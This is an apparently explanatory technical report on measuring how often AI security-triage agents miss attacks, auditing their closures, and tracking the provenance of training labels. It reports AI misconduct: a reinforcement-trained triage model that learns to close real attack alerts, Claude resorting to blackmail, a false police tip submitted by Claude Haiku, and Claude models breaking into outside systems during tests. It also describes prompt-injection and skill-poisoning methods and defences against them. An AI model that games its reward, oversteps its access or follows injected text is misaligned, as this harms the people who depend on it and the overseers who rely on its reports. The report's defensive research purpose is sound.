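In medicine, this problem is called verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy and five of those have cancer. Among patients who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if the biopsied patients in each group resemble the rest, about 67 patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal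 scans have cancer, so the scan detects only about 57% of cancers. This correction depends heavily on the five cancers found after normal scans. Finding six would lower the estimate to 53%, and finding four would raise it to 63%. In the paper's simulations, such corrections were inadequate when there were few such false negatives.

### Attacks that a triage model erases

Testers can measure recall directly if they know about every attack in advance. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, November 2026) simulated a company network based on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure. The standard version has 200 people, 343 devices and 23 services, and produces about 415,000 log events a day. Canale added 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembles them, such as engineers using emergency access during a real outage. Conventional software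 combined warning signs into alerts. A language model then read each alert, with up to 25 of the events behind it, and could close it as benign.

The conventional software detected 39 of 73 attacks over a day and a half. The table shows what reached analysts without a language model and with each of two Google models.

| | No language model | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
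| False alarms per day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Precision | 57% | 88% | 88% |
| Recall | 53% | 30% | 37% |
| Detected attacks erased | – | 17 of 39 (44%) | 12 of 39 (31%) |

A company that looked only at the alerts reaching its analysts would have seen false alarms fall by about 90% and precision rise to 88%, but would have missed the fall in recall.

Canale counts an attack as erased only if none of its alerts reaches an analyst. Counting closed alerts instead can understate or overstate the harm. Many closed alerts are false alarms, so a high closure rate looks like success. But closing an alert from a real attack does little harm if an analyst sees another alert from the same attack. Flash-Lite closed 31 of the 59 alerts that showed it part of an attack, but it erased 17 attacks.

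Canale also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to do the triage. The first stage was supervised training on labelled alerts. The second used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same alert and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Canale left ten attack types out of the training to see how the model would handle new ones.

| Training | Attack alerts closed, new types | Attack alerts closed, familiar types | False alarms closed |
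| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 36% | 11% | 89% |
| Supervised, two passes | 13% | 2% | 89% |
| One supervised pass, then GRPO (six runs) | 43–86% | 14–34% | 94–99% |

The reward may explain why GRPO made the model close more attacks. Closing a false alarm earned 1 and closing an attack earned −1, while sending an alert for review earned 0.5 if it was an attack and 0 otherwise. If an alert has a probability *p* of being an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2*p* on average and sending it for review earns 0.5*p*. Closing therefore earns more on average whenever *p* is below 0.4, a far higher risk than a security team would accept. Canale could not confirm this explanation, because the trained models stated 90% confidence in every answer. A fivefold penalty for closing an attack reduced the closures of new types from 57% to 43% in one run, but in another they rose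 from 68% to 70%.

GRPO appeared to help when the training data included all the attack types, reducing the share of attack alerts closed from 27% to 16% in a single run. A developer who tested only on familiar types would have concluded that GRPO made the model safer. The starting model also mattered, since GRPO increased closures even of familiar types in the runs that left ten types out.

### Limiting what the model may close

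Canale's remedy is a fixed policy in ordinary code. The detection software gives each alert a risk score, and the model may close an alert only if the score is below 0.9 and the model states at least 90% confidence. In the test with 39 detected attacks, this policy kept 6 of the 17 attacks that Flash-Lite had erased, but added 4.6 false alarms a day.

A complete system with better detection software did much better. It detected 127 attacks in three simulated worlds, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of what Gemini 4 decided. The model erased none of the other 25, while reducing false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new worlds, it erased 4 of the 23 attacks left for it to decide on.

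The detection software seems to have mattered more than the policy, to which Canale gives much of the credit. Without the limits on closing, recall in the three original worlds would have fallen only from 60.7% to 58.7%, a difference of four attacks. In one world, Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks with the simpler detection software and 67% with the better version. The better version spreads suspicion to linked people, devices and services, so an attack usually raises several alerts and is still kept if the model closes one.

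### What a simulator can establish

In a simulator, Canale knew the right answer for every event, could change one part of the system at a time and could keep attack types out of training. The results are good evidence that a triage model can look better to its operators while it erases attacks, but they do not show how many attacks the same model would erase in a real company.

The simulated company suffered about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would, so the precision figures in particular will not apply to real companies. Its logs were also unusually complete. Canale tried the detection software on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include intrusions by a test team. The software found the intruders only once within a tolerable number of false alarms.

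Canale argues that the good results are therefore best cases, while the failures appeared even under favourable conditions. This argument is reasonable for detection but less convincing for triage, because Canale designed the harmless activity to resemble attacks, and real alerts may be easier to tell apart.

### Auditing closed alerts

A company can estimate its own agent's recall by reviewing a random sample of closed alerts. Lawyers use a similar method when they search large document collections for evidence. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) estimates recall from random samples of both the documents a search returned and those it did not.

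Suppose analysts review 100 of the 900 closed alerts each day. They find nothing if all six missed attacks are among the 800 alerts they leave out. The probability of this is

(800 × 799 × 798 × 797 × 796 × 795) / (900 × 899 × 898 × 897 × 896 × 895) ≈ 0.49

So the audit finds no attacks on about 49% of days. After one such day, the company could use the exact method in Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari to say with 95% confidence only that the agent missed no more than 25 attacks that day. Its recall could be as low as 14/39, or 36%.

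A month of reviews is more informative. In 30 days, analysts review 3,000 of the 27,000 closed alerts and find an average of 20 of the 180 missed attacks, with a standard deviation of 4.2, so totals between 12 and 28 would be unsurprising. Each attack they find represents nine, because they review one closed alert in nine. If they find exactly 20, the company estimates that the agent missed 180 attacks and caught 420 of 600, a recall of 70%. The 95% interval runs from about 110 to 278 missed attacks, which puts recall between 60% and 79%.

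This estimate is useful, but it takes a lot of analysts' time. The audit doubles the number of alerts they examine, and they need about 150 reviews, or 25 hours at ten minutes each, to find one missed attack.

Choosing alerts more cleverly cannot, in general, avoid the need for many reviews. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that ruling out *m* or more missed attacks among *N* closed alerts takes on the order of *N*/*m* reviews, even if analysts use each result to choose the next alert. For example, to show that an agent with 420 known detections caught at least 90% of a month's attacks, a company must rule out 47 or more misses among 27,000 closed alerts. About 1,670 random reviews are enough if analysts find no attacks in them.

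Some security companies describe smaller audits. Expel's *How to measure SOC quality* uses a method from industrial quality control to select about 20 of roughly 500 daily alerts. Tevet (2025), in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC*, says Intezer's analysts re-evaluate a random 5% of the alerts its system handles. In the example of 1,000 alerts, a 5% sample would contain none of the six missed attacks on 73% of days. Over a month, the samples would include about nine missed attacks, enough to notice a serious problem but too few to measure recall closely.

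InfoGuard's *AI Analyses in the SOC* describes checking larger samples when quality falls and smaller ones when it stays high. This works for common errors. But a small sample will usually contain no missed attacks, and the company may then take the clean result as a reason to check even less.

### Reviewers who do not see the verdict

These calculations are correct only if reviewers recognise every attack they examine. In Bono's phishing trial, the recognition rate was 54% when reviewers saw the agent's verdict and 83% when it was hidden. At those rates, reviewers who saw the verdicts would find about 11 of the 20 missed attacks in the monthly sample, and the company would estimate recall at 81%. Reviewers who did not see them would find about 17, and the estimate would be 74%, closer to the true 70%.

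Even if the verdict is hidden, reviewers can infer it if they know that the agent closed every alert in the audit, so the company should mix in some escalated alerts. A second analyst should also confirm each reported attack, because reviewers can mistake harmless alerts for attacks. If they did so 1% of the time, they would report about 30 false attacks a month, more than the number of real attacks they found.

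*The record is part of the task* (2026), a study of programs that classify maintenance and safety reports, describes an audit by engineers at GE. They reviewed all 168 cases in a test set of 1,279 where the model disagreed with the recorded label. The audit was not blind, because the engineers saw both the label and the model's answer, and the paper acknowledges that this may have influenced them. Nobody audited the cases where the model and the label agreed. Such an audit can reveal a mistake in either the model's answer or the label, but not the same mistake in both. When an agent is trained on its own verdicts, its answers and the labels will often contain the same mistakes.

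Doctors sometimes have to accept a weaker check for people who test negative. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the standard follow-up test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on seeing no signs of a clot during a follow-up period. A security team does much the same when it treats an alert as harmless because no breach followed.

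### Attacks with known answers

A company can measure recall with less work by planting attacks, because it already knows that the agent should escalate the resulting alerts. Its own testers carry out harmless imitations of attacks, and the company counts how many of the alerts the agent escalates. At a recall of 70%, about 110 planted attacks would give an estimate as precise as the one from 3,000 reviews.

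The result applies only to the kinds of attack the testers thought of. Canale's complete system detected 88% of attacks of the types used to tune its rules, but only 17% of attacks of types held out from tuning. Random audits are slower, but they can find attacks that nobody thought to plant.

Researchers can also replay recorded attacks and hide the answers. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) did this with four days of network records. Agents had to search the records themselves before deciding on each of 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. The researchers tested five ways of organising an agent's work, all with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The agents missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. The design that sent the fewest alerts to analysts (8.5%) missed 54% of the attack alerts.

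The records of their investigations help explain the misses. One agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. It apparently took an empty search result as evidence that the alert was harmless. Asking agents to review their own work made their decisions less accurate. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

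Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which a separate agent challenges each decision and dismissal requires stronger evidence than escalation. It missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts, but this result is hard to interpret because two detection rules, both for web server errors, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating only the alerts from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. A better test would include harmless alerts from the same rules.

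### Frozen test sets

Developers who want to compare versions of an agent need a frozen test set, a fixed collection of cases with independent labels. If reviewers see a model's suggestions while they label the cases, the model's score can rise even though the model hasn't improved, as F1 did in the anchoring experiment.

A frozen test set becomes less representative as attacks change. Canale trained a malware detector on three months of samples and tested it on the following eleven. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of the monthly total. In the months reported, the detector caught 70% to 96% of this new malware and 97% to 99% of malware from familiar families. A test set frozen at the start would have contained none of the later families, so the detector's score on it would have stayed at the higher figures.

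Companies can add a dated batch of newly audited cases each month and keep the old ones to check that the agent has not lost earlier abilities. But Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that developers cannot use the same labels both to design a new version and to certify it. If developers use the month's 20 discovered attacks to improve the agent, they need a fresh audit to measure the result. Splitting the attacks between training and testing leaves only about ten for each.

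A model may also have read the answers to a public test set in training. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, took 25 incident investigations from websites that train security analysts, where written solutions are freely available. They reworded the descriptions, removed the names of companies and users, and gave the files neutral names. A model might still recognise an incident from the evidence, so they also tested models on tasks published after the models' training data ended.

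### Finding out where a score comes from

An agent can also find answers during the test if it reads past cases before it decides, as Elastic's agents do. If one of those past cases is nearly identical to the test alert, the agent can score well by copying the earlier verdict.

*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, July 2026) proposed a way to measure this, called auditing "success provenance". The researchers gave agents 135 general knowledge questions and a collection of documents to search. Each agent answered every question under three conditions. In the "clean" condition, it had only the intended documents. In the "gold" condition, the researchers added a statement of the correct answer, and in the "sham" condition they added the same statement with a wrong answer of the same type. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over four ways of presenting the documents.

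| Model | Clean | Gold | Sham |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

The gold and sham scores differed by 19 to 26 percentage points, but they would have been similar if the agents had merely benefited from an extra document. Many answers therefore followed whatever the added statement said. Supplying the answers also hid a difference between models. The larger Qwen model led the smaller one by 5.0 points in the clean condition but trailed it by 0.6 points in the gold condition.

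Luo and Peng also tried to detect copying from the agents' logs. They looked for a single document that contained most of the words in both the question and the agent's answer. This worked well when one document gave the answer away, with an AUC of at least 0.92. When they split the answer between two documents, the AUC fell to 0.38 for one model and 0.14 for another, worse than guessing. But gold scores were still 12 to 15 points higher than sham scores, so the agents were using the supplied answers.

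A security team could adapt the method by running each test alert three times: without past cases, with past cases that carry correct verdicts, and with the same cases carrying wrong verdicts. If the agent's verdict changes when the past verdicts do, its score partly measures the quality of the case history. Some use of history is desirable in daily work, but the team should know how much the agent depends on it.

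The method measures what an agent does with a planted answer but not how often real tests contain one. It also cannot detect answers that a model learned in training. An agent fine-tuned on its own past cases could remember their verdicts and score well even in the clean condition.

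## Recording where each training example came from

An analyst may have investigated an alert labelled "benign" for half an hour, approved the agent's verdict with a click, or never looked at it. A trainer can tell these cases apart only if someone kept the record's provenance, meaning where each part came from, who or what changed it, and which other records it draws on. Provenance lets a trainer find the labels that depended on the agent's own output, but it does not correct them.

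### One alert and its history

The table shows an invented record with enough history for this purpose. A login to an employee's account from Portugal triggered an alert, which the agent closed. Two weeks later, a random audit found that a thief had logged in with a stolen session cookie.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Source of the input | Sign-in log from the company's identity system; help-desk ticket with the text "I'm travelling in Portugal this week" |
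| Contributor | The employee's account, which sent the ticket |
| What acted | Triage model version 12, with skill version 7 and three past cases in its context |
| Agent's verdict | Benign, 4 March |
| First label | Benign; the case system copied it from the verdict |
| Second label | Attack; an analyst set it on 18 March, in a random audit of one closed alert in nine |
| Did the analyst see the verdict? | No |
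| Later outcome | Investigators confirmed the theft on 2 April |
| Transformations | Model version 12 summarised the ticket; a script replaced the employee's name with a code |

The first label stays in the record after the correction, because a trainer needs both labels to measure how often the agent is wrong. The record also has to show what the analyst wrote and what a workflow wrote, not just the analyst's name, because a workflow may have written the closure notes, as with Elastic's one-click button. The outcome field needs an entry for "nobody has looked", or readers will take an empty field to mean there was no breach.

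In the earlier example of a month with 30,000 alerts, analysts examined the 3,000 that the agent escalated and audited 3,000 of the 27,000 that it closed. The trainer needs provenance to know that 24,000 of the 30,000 labels (80%) are copies of the agent's verdicts, 3,000 come from analysts who knew that the agent had escalated the alert, and 3,000 come from the audit. Only the audit labels are independent, provided that the audit hid the agent's verdicts.

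The same fields help after something has gone wrong. If version 12 turns out to miss stolen cookies, the trainer can list every label that version set and every later case in which an agent read one of its closures. If a thief controlled the employee's account in March, investigators can look for other decisions that relied on what was written from it that month.

Working systems often record only part of where their data came from. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a shared memory store for AI agents in which each memory has four provenance fields: the agent that created it, the interface it came through, that agent's trust score at the time, and a dated list of later changes. These fields are enough to find everything a compromised agent wrote, but they don't show what the agent had read before it wrote a memory or whether a person checked it.

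### Following a record through a graph

A training example usually draws on other records, as the closed alert drew on three past cases. A provenance graph represents these connections. Its nodes are pieces of information, such as the ticket and its summary, and the steps that used or produced them, such as a database search. Its arrows run from each piece of information to the steps that used it, and from each step to what it produced. An investigator can follow the arrows backwards from a training example to find everything that contributed to it, or forwards from the thief's ticket to find everything the ticket may have affected.

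*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes what influenced an agent's decision from what supported it. A past case can sway the agent towards closing an alert without being evidence that the alert is harmless. A log of what the agent read therefore shows only what may have influenced the decision, and someone still has to judge whether the past case justified it. None of the benchmarks the survey catalogues tests a complete chain of provenance.

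When a step combines several inputs, the output needs a mark of its own. Let *S*(*x*) be the set of original sources behind an item *x*, and *t*(*x*) its level of trust. A cautious rule for an output *y* made from inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ is

*S*(*y*) = *S*(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ *S*(*x*ₙ)

*t*(*y*) = min(*t*(*x*₁), …, *t*(*x*ₙ))

An output that combines several records keeps all their sources and takes the lowest of their trust levels, so mixing a doubtful claim with reliable ones never makes it look reliable. For example, if the company's sign-in log has trust 1 and a ticket that any account holder can write has trust 0, a summary of the two has trust 0.

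The drawback is that nearly everything ends up at 0, because a triage agent reads material from attackers all day. Marking the input and the label separately helps. A phishing email is untrusted by any standard, but a detector needs such emails to learn from, and the trainer mainly wants to know whether an independent person labelled it. The input still needs a mark showing who contributed it, because the dictionary attack on SpamBayes succeeded with correctly labelled spam.

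### How claims gain authority as they lose their source

Software can copy a file's mark along with the file, but preserving marks is much harder when a language model paraphrases or summarises. The new text may share no phrase with the old, and the model may have drawn on any part of its context, so the software cannot determine which inputs mattered. It can attach the marks of everything the model read, which brings back the problem of marking everything as untrusted, or it can attach marks based on a guess about which inputs the model used.

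Text can also gain authority while its content stays almost the same. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of agents that learn from their own experience, gives the example of notes recording that a user wants short answers in one project. If a summary of the notes leaves out the project, the preference becomes a general one.

Something similar could happen to the thief's ticket. It begins as "I'm travelling in Portugal this week". The model's summary reads "User is travelling in Portugal", and the closure note reads "Travel confirmed". A skill distilled from many such notes then includes an instruction to expect logins from Portugal, which later agents will follow even though it began as a claim by whoever controlled the account.

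This can happen without an attacker. The survey describes a benchmark called PASB, in which an agent hears ordinary claims in conversation and decides what to store. The agent may drop the name of the person who made a claim, record an opinion as fact, or apply the claim more widely than the speaker meant. Another benchmark, AuthMem-Bench, uses pairs of histories that contain the same claim and lead to the same task, but the claim's source permits the agent to use it for that task in only one of them. If the agent condenses both histories into the same memory, a later agent cannot tell whether it may use the claim. Checking the memory for factual errors would not reveal the problem, because the claim may be true in both cases.

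A summary can contain an instruction that no single source contained. In one attack that the survey covers, the attacker splits an instruction into fragments across several sources. A filter accepts each fragment, and the summarising model then joins them into an instruction that an agent can act on. Someone therefore has to check the summary as well as the sources.

The program around the model can also lose source labels. Some agent programs rebuild the context for each call to the model, and text from a web page may come back labeled as a user message. The model can then follow instructions from the web page as if the user had written them, even when it correctly applies its rules about whom to obey.

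Keeping the original text and linking each summary to it would let a reviewer see that "Travel confirmed" is based on one ticket. Some data derived from a bad record will still be hard to find because, according to the survey, summarising and similar steps "partially dissolve lineage".

### Marks reported by the agent or enforced by software

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and colleagues, 2026) has the agent itself record where its data came from. The system defends against prompt injection by examining an agent's actions before they run. It adds fields to every tool, where the agent must state the source of each value it passes to the tool and whether it copied, derived or invented that value. The software removes these fields before the tool runs and builds a provenance graph from them.

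The system treats the user's request and the company's own records as trusted, and incoming emails and web pages as untrusted. One of its measures is depth, the number of untrusted reads in a row that led to a value. A trusted source has depth 0, and an untrusted read has a depth one greater than the deepest input that led to it. If an email sends the agent to a web page that supplies an account number, that number has depth 2, which Sequeira and colleagues regard as a sign that someone is disguising its origin.

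A small classifier uses 17 measures of this kind to allow an action, block it or pass it on for further checks. The next check is a list of values from past legitimate work, and the last is a language model that compares the action with the user's request. Knowing where a value came from can settle some cases that a list alone cannot. In one set of tests, the same colleague's email address was a proper recipient in some tasks and the attacker's chosen target in others. In the attack, the address had come from a document instead of the user.

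An injection that misleads the agent might also make it misreport its sources. The software therefore checks whether a value that the agent attributes to the user appears in the user's request, and whether it appears word for word in untrusted text. If the software cannot identify a source, it treats the source as unknown. These checks catch copied values but can miss paraphrased ones. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that the checks reduce reliance on the agent's own account but do not remove it.

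On the researchers' own collection of 5,380 traces, the system blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of legitimate work. On tasks from two existing benchmarks, the same trained system still blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of legitimate work, because much of that work differed from what it had learned was normal in the researchers' collection.

CaMeL, an older defence, uses software to enforce the marks. It plans from the user's request alone and attaches permissions to each piece of data, so untrusted text cannot change the plan. The table compares CaMeL with Agent-Sentry on the existing benchmarks. Each version of Agent-Sentry was tested on traces that were not used to fit it.

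| System | Who keeps the marks | Attacks blocked | Legitimate work allowed | Time per trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-Sentry, trained classifier | Agent reports, software checks | 91.2% | 69.1% | 4.3 s |
| Agent-Sentry, fixed rules | Agent reports, software checks | 93.2% | 87.1% | 5.5 s |
| CaMeL | Software | 99.3% | 31.0% | 26.6 s |

The paper's abstract gives better figures for Agent-Sentry, 94.3% and 95.1%, but these come from rules tested on the same traces they were fitted to. The comparison also involves more than who keeps the marks, since CaMeL restricts what an agent may plan. The injections used standard wordings that predate Agent-Sentry and do not ask the agent to lie about its sources, which an attacker who knew about the marks would probably try.

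The choice is easier for training data than for live defence, because a company can record an action without deciding whether to block it. The software that runs the agent can log every document it passes to the model without asking the agent. That list is complete but too long, and the agent's own account is shorter but may be wrong, so it seems best to store both in separate fields. Wang and colleagues likewise treat how a provenance record was produced as an attribute worth recording.

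They also find that few systems report any protection against later changes to the record. A common technique is to store with each log entry a short fingerprint computed from the previous entry, so that if someone changes an entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored with the next one. This reveals tampering, but not whether the original entry was true.

Agent-Sentry examines only actions, so it would miss an injection that merely makes the agent summarise an email wrongly. A company could then store the wrong summary and train on it.

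### Requiring support from several origins

Chen and colleagues, who showed that one contributor's repeated traces can plant an instruction in a shared skill, also tried a defence they call a provenance-diversity gate. Before a lesson enters the skill, the gate checks that it has support from at least three users and three clusters, meaning groups of contributors who seem to belong together. It also rejects a lesson if one contributor dominates the support, and it penalises traces with very similar wording.

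An instruction to send out confidential data reached the skill in all 25 trials without the gate and in none of the 25 trials with it. This appears to be the most direct published test of provenance as a defence against poisoned traces, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The gate requires traces from three clusters, and all the poisoned traces in each trial came from one, so it was certain to reject them. The trials confirm that the gate works as designed, but do not measure how hard it is to evade. Chen and colleagues warn that coordinated fake users may imitate diversity.

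The gate accepted the only legitimate lesson it was tested on, which had support from five varied sessions. A gate that wrongly rejected half of all legitimate lessons would pass this test half the time. Wrong rejections matter because a useful lesson may lack such varied support if it comes from one specialist who handles a rare kind of case.

The test also assumed that someone had already grouped the traces by the lesson they support. In practice, software would have to recognise when differently worded traces support the same lesson. If it wrongly grouped a planted step with honest traces about something similar, the users behind those traces would count as supporters of the planted step.

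Once a poisoned skill is in use, honest users' traces can support it too. In the earlier illustration, 15 of 30 traces repeated the planted behaviour. If each trace records which version of the skill the agent had loaded, a trainer can see that all 15 came from agents using the poisoned skill and none arose independently. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping these histories and any traces that contradict a lesson, and testing agents without the skill to see whether they still show the behaviour. They have not tried this over several cycles.

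### From a bad behaviour back to its examples

Provenance can also help find poisoned data. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo and colleagues (2017) group training examples by origin, such as the device that sent them. They train a model with and without each group and compare the two models on trusted data. If the model does better without a group, they treat that group as poisoned. Nelson and colleagues had earlier measured the effect of individual emails on a spam filter, but one record from a coordinated attack may have little effect by itself. Testing all of a source's records together shows their combined effect and needs fewer training runs.

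In the triage example, a company could train one model with the 24,000 labels copied from version 12 and another without them, then test both on the missed attacks that the audit found. If the second model caught more of these attacks, the copied labels probably caused the first to miss them. Testing on the ordinary case file would make the first model look better, because that file's labels contain version 12's mistakes. The test can also miss a backdoor, because both models would perform the same on trusted data that lacks the trigger. If someone spreads a few poisoned records over many sources, each source will look almost clean.

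Other methods do not need recorded origins. An influence function estimates how much the loss on a particular output would rise if training had left out one example *z*:

(1/*n*) ∇*L*(output)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *n* is the number of training examples. Each ∇*L* is a gradient, which shows how the loss changes as the weights change, and *H* measures the curvature of the training loss. If the output is the wrong verdict on the stolen cookie, a high value indicates that the example pushed the model towards that verdict. Koh and Liang applied the method to modern classifiers in 2017, and Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic extended it in 2023 to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

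The formula is an approximation, and it works especially poorly for repeated errors. If 180 similar attacks are labeled "benign", removing any one of them changes very little, although together they cause the mistake. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan and colleagues (2022) work with groups of examples instead. They start from a known misclassification, cluster the training examples by their effect on the model, and discard the clusters that the attack does not need until only the poisoned examples remain. They tested this on image and malware classifiers, which are much simpler than an agent that writes and acts over many steps.

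Explanations for large commercial models can be much vaguer. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic investigated why Claude had resorted to blackmail and came to believe that the behaviour originated in internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. This may be right, but it identifies a kind of text rather than particular documents, so it doesn't show which examples to remove.

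### A genuine origin does not make a record true

A record can be wrong even if its history is complete and authentic. In *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026) had groups of agents answer questions about attached files, then corrupted the information the agents extracted, for example by swapping columns in a table. They compared 614 pairs of runs. In 15.3% of the runs, the agents went through much the same steps as before, at about the usual cost, but gave a wrong answer. In 40.3%, they took noticeably different steps but still gave the right answer. A normal-looking log is therefore poor evidence of a correct answer. The researchers also logged which earlier outputs each output depended on. In a real system, people could use such a log to find what else depended on a bad table, but only after someone had found that the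 table was bad.

A contributor's good record doesn't guarantee that its later entries will be true, either. Bhardwaj simulated an agent that behaved normally for 100 operations and then began writing false memories. Over the next 100 operations, its trust score fell from 0.90 to 0.25, below the 0.3 at which the system blocks further writing. But if each false memory counted equally against the agent, about three-quarters of them would have been in the store before the system blocked it. The earliest would also have a trust score of about 0.9 in their provenance fields.

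Sometimes nobody who holds a record knows that an AI wrote it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

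This case shows how easily a record's origin can be lost between organisations, though there is no sign that anyone trained a model on the tip. The spam mark kept the tip away from detectives but did not reveal who had written it. Anthropic could connect the tip to its model, while the police had only a submitted form. Good provenance records inside either organisation would not have reached the other. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists sensitive forms that Claude wrongly submitted on real websites as one of four categories of unintended action.

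### Missing history, storage and privacy

Reconstructing a missing history can take a lot of work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems because a misconfiguration had connected the test machines to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have had internet access, but this search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found no further incidents as serious.

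A field showing whether each machine had internet access would have narrowed this search considerably, but only if software had filled it in by testing the connection. A field copied from the test's description would have shown no access, because the models' instructions described a simulation without internet. Provenance records should therefore include what happened as well as what someone intended.

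Storing the fields takes little space. In a test with 10,000 short memories, Bhardwaj's system used 1.4 kilobytes for each, including the content. At that rate, records of 1,000 alerts a day would take about half a gigabyte a year. The full text that an agent reads takes far more space, though a company can store each document once and have many records point to it.

Privacy is a harder problem. The invented record shows where an employee was, what they wrote and which analyst corrected the label. If a company replaces names with stable codes, a trainer can still count separate contributors, but anyone with the key can recover the names, and travel details may identify a person even without the key. Deleting personal data can also break the link between a summary and its source. If a company deletes the employee's ticket, it needs the graph to find the summary and the skill that came from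 it. Bhardwaj's system lets a user erase learned preferences with one command, but this leaves the stored memories in place.

Older records will have permanent gaps, because a company that adds these fields today cannot find out whether an analyst saw the agent's verdict two years ago. Dates sometimes help, since a label set before the agent was first used cannot have depended on it. For the rest, the correct entry is "unknown", and a trainer should not assume those labels were independent of the agent.

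## Deciding what enters the next training run, and undoing mistakes

Once a company knows where its labels came from, it needs rules for which records to train on. It can hold new records for a time, then admit them according to how they got their labels, limit how many come from one contributor, compare the batch with records it trusts, test a model trained on the batch, and release that model gradually. Researchers have tested some of these six steps separately, but there appears to be no published test of all six together.

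### Waiting for outcomes

A hold keeps recent records out of training until their outcomes have had time to appear. Otherwise, a fraudulent payment could enter the data as a good one because the cardholder has not noticed the charge yet. Stripe, for example, leaves out the last 60 days of payments.

A hold also makes it harder to time an attack. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies, describes this risk for Wikipedia, which publishes a copy of its pages twice a month. Someone who knows the schedule can make false edits just before the copy is made, leaving editors no time to correct them. By one estimate, attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. NSA advises such sites to copy their pages in a random order, or to freeze edits long enough to review them.

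Waiting helps only if evidence can arrive in the meantime. A bad payment may lead to a chargeback, but a closed alert usually yields no further evidence unless someone audits it. For triage, the hold should therefore last until analysts have finished the audit and a second analyst has confirmed any attacks.

Holding records back makes the training data less current. With a 60-day hold and monthly retraining, the newest records behind the model are 60 days old on the day of release and 90 days old just before the next one. Admitting confirmed frauds at once and holding back only the payments that look good would leave the most recent weeks of data with nothing except fraud. The model could then learn to treat anything new in those weeks, such as a recently launched phone, as a sign of fraud. A hand-written detection rule is a safer way to cover a new attack until the records are ready.

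### One day of alerts

Sorting records by the origin of their labels stops the agent's successor from learning the agent's verdicts as correct answers. A sensible rule is to accept a label only if a person reached it by investigating the case. Records with one-click approvals, copies of the agent's verdict or labels of unknown origin are treated as unlabelled.

On one day, the agent escalated 100 of the 1,000 alerts, and analysts investigated all 100. They also audited a random 100 of the 900 alerts the agent had closed, without seeing its verdicts, and found one of the six attacks it had missed. An audit of this size would find exactly one of six missed attacks on about 37% of days. One contractor's laptop raised 30 of the false alarms, but the company accepts at most ten records a day from any one device for training.

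| Alerts | Enter as attacks | Enter as benign | Left out by the cap | Stay unlabelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escalated and investigated | 14 | 66 | 20 | 0 |
| Closed and audited | 1 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed, not audited | 0 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 15 | 165 | 20 | 800 |

If the analysts were right, all 180 labels that enter the training data are correct. The five attacks that nobody found are among the 800 unlabelled alerts. If a breach later exposes one of them, the company can add it to the training data, labelled as an attack.

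Setting aside 795 harmless alerts avoids labelling five attacks "benign". This agent does not recognise those attacks, so mislabelling them would pass its blind spot on to the next version. The precaution may still seem wasteful because, in a similar case, adding unchecked transactions as "genuine" improved fraud detection on Worldline's card payments.

The lost volume also matters less than it appears to, because the audited alerts are a random sample of all the closed ones. Each audited alert can count nine times in training, similar to how Stripe weights the payments it releases. The day's weighted total is then 14 + 9 = 23 attacks, close to the true 20, and over many days the weighted average would match the true one.

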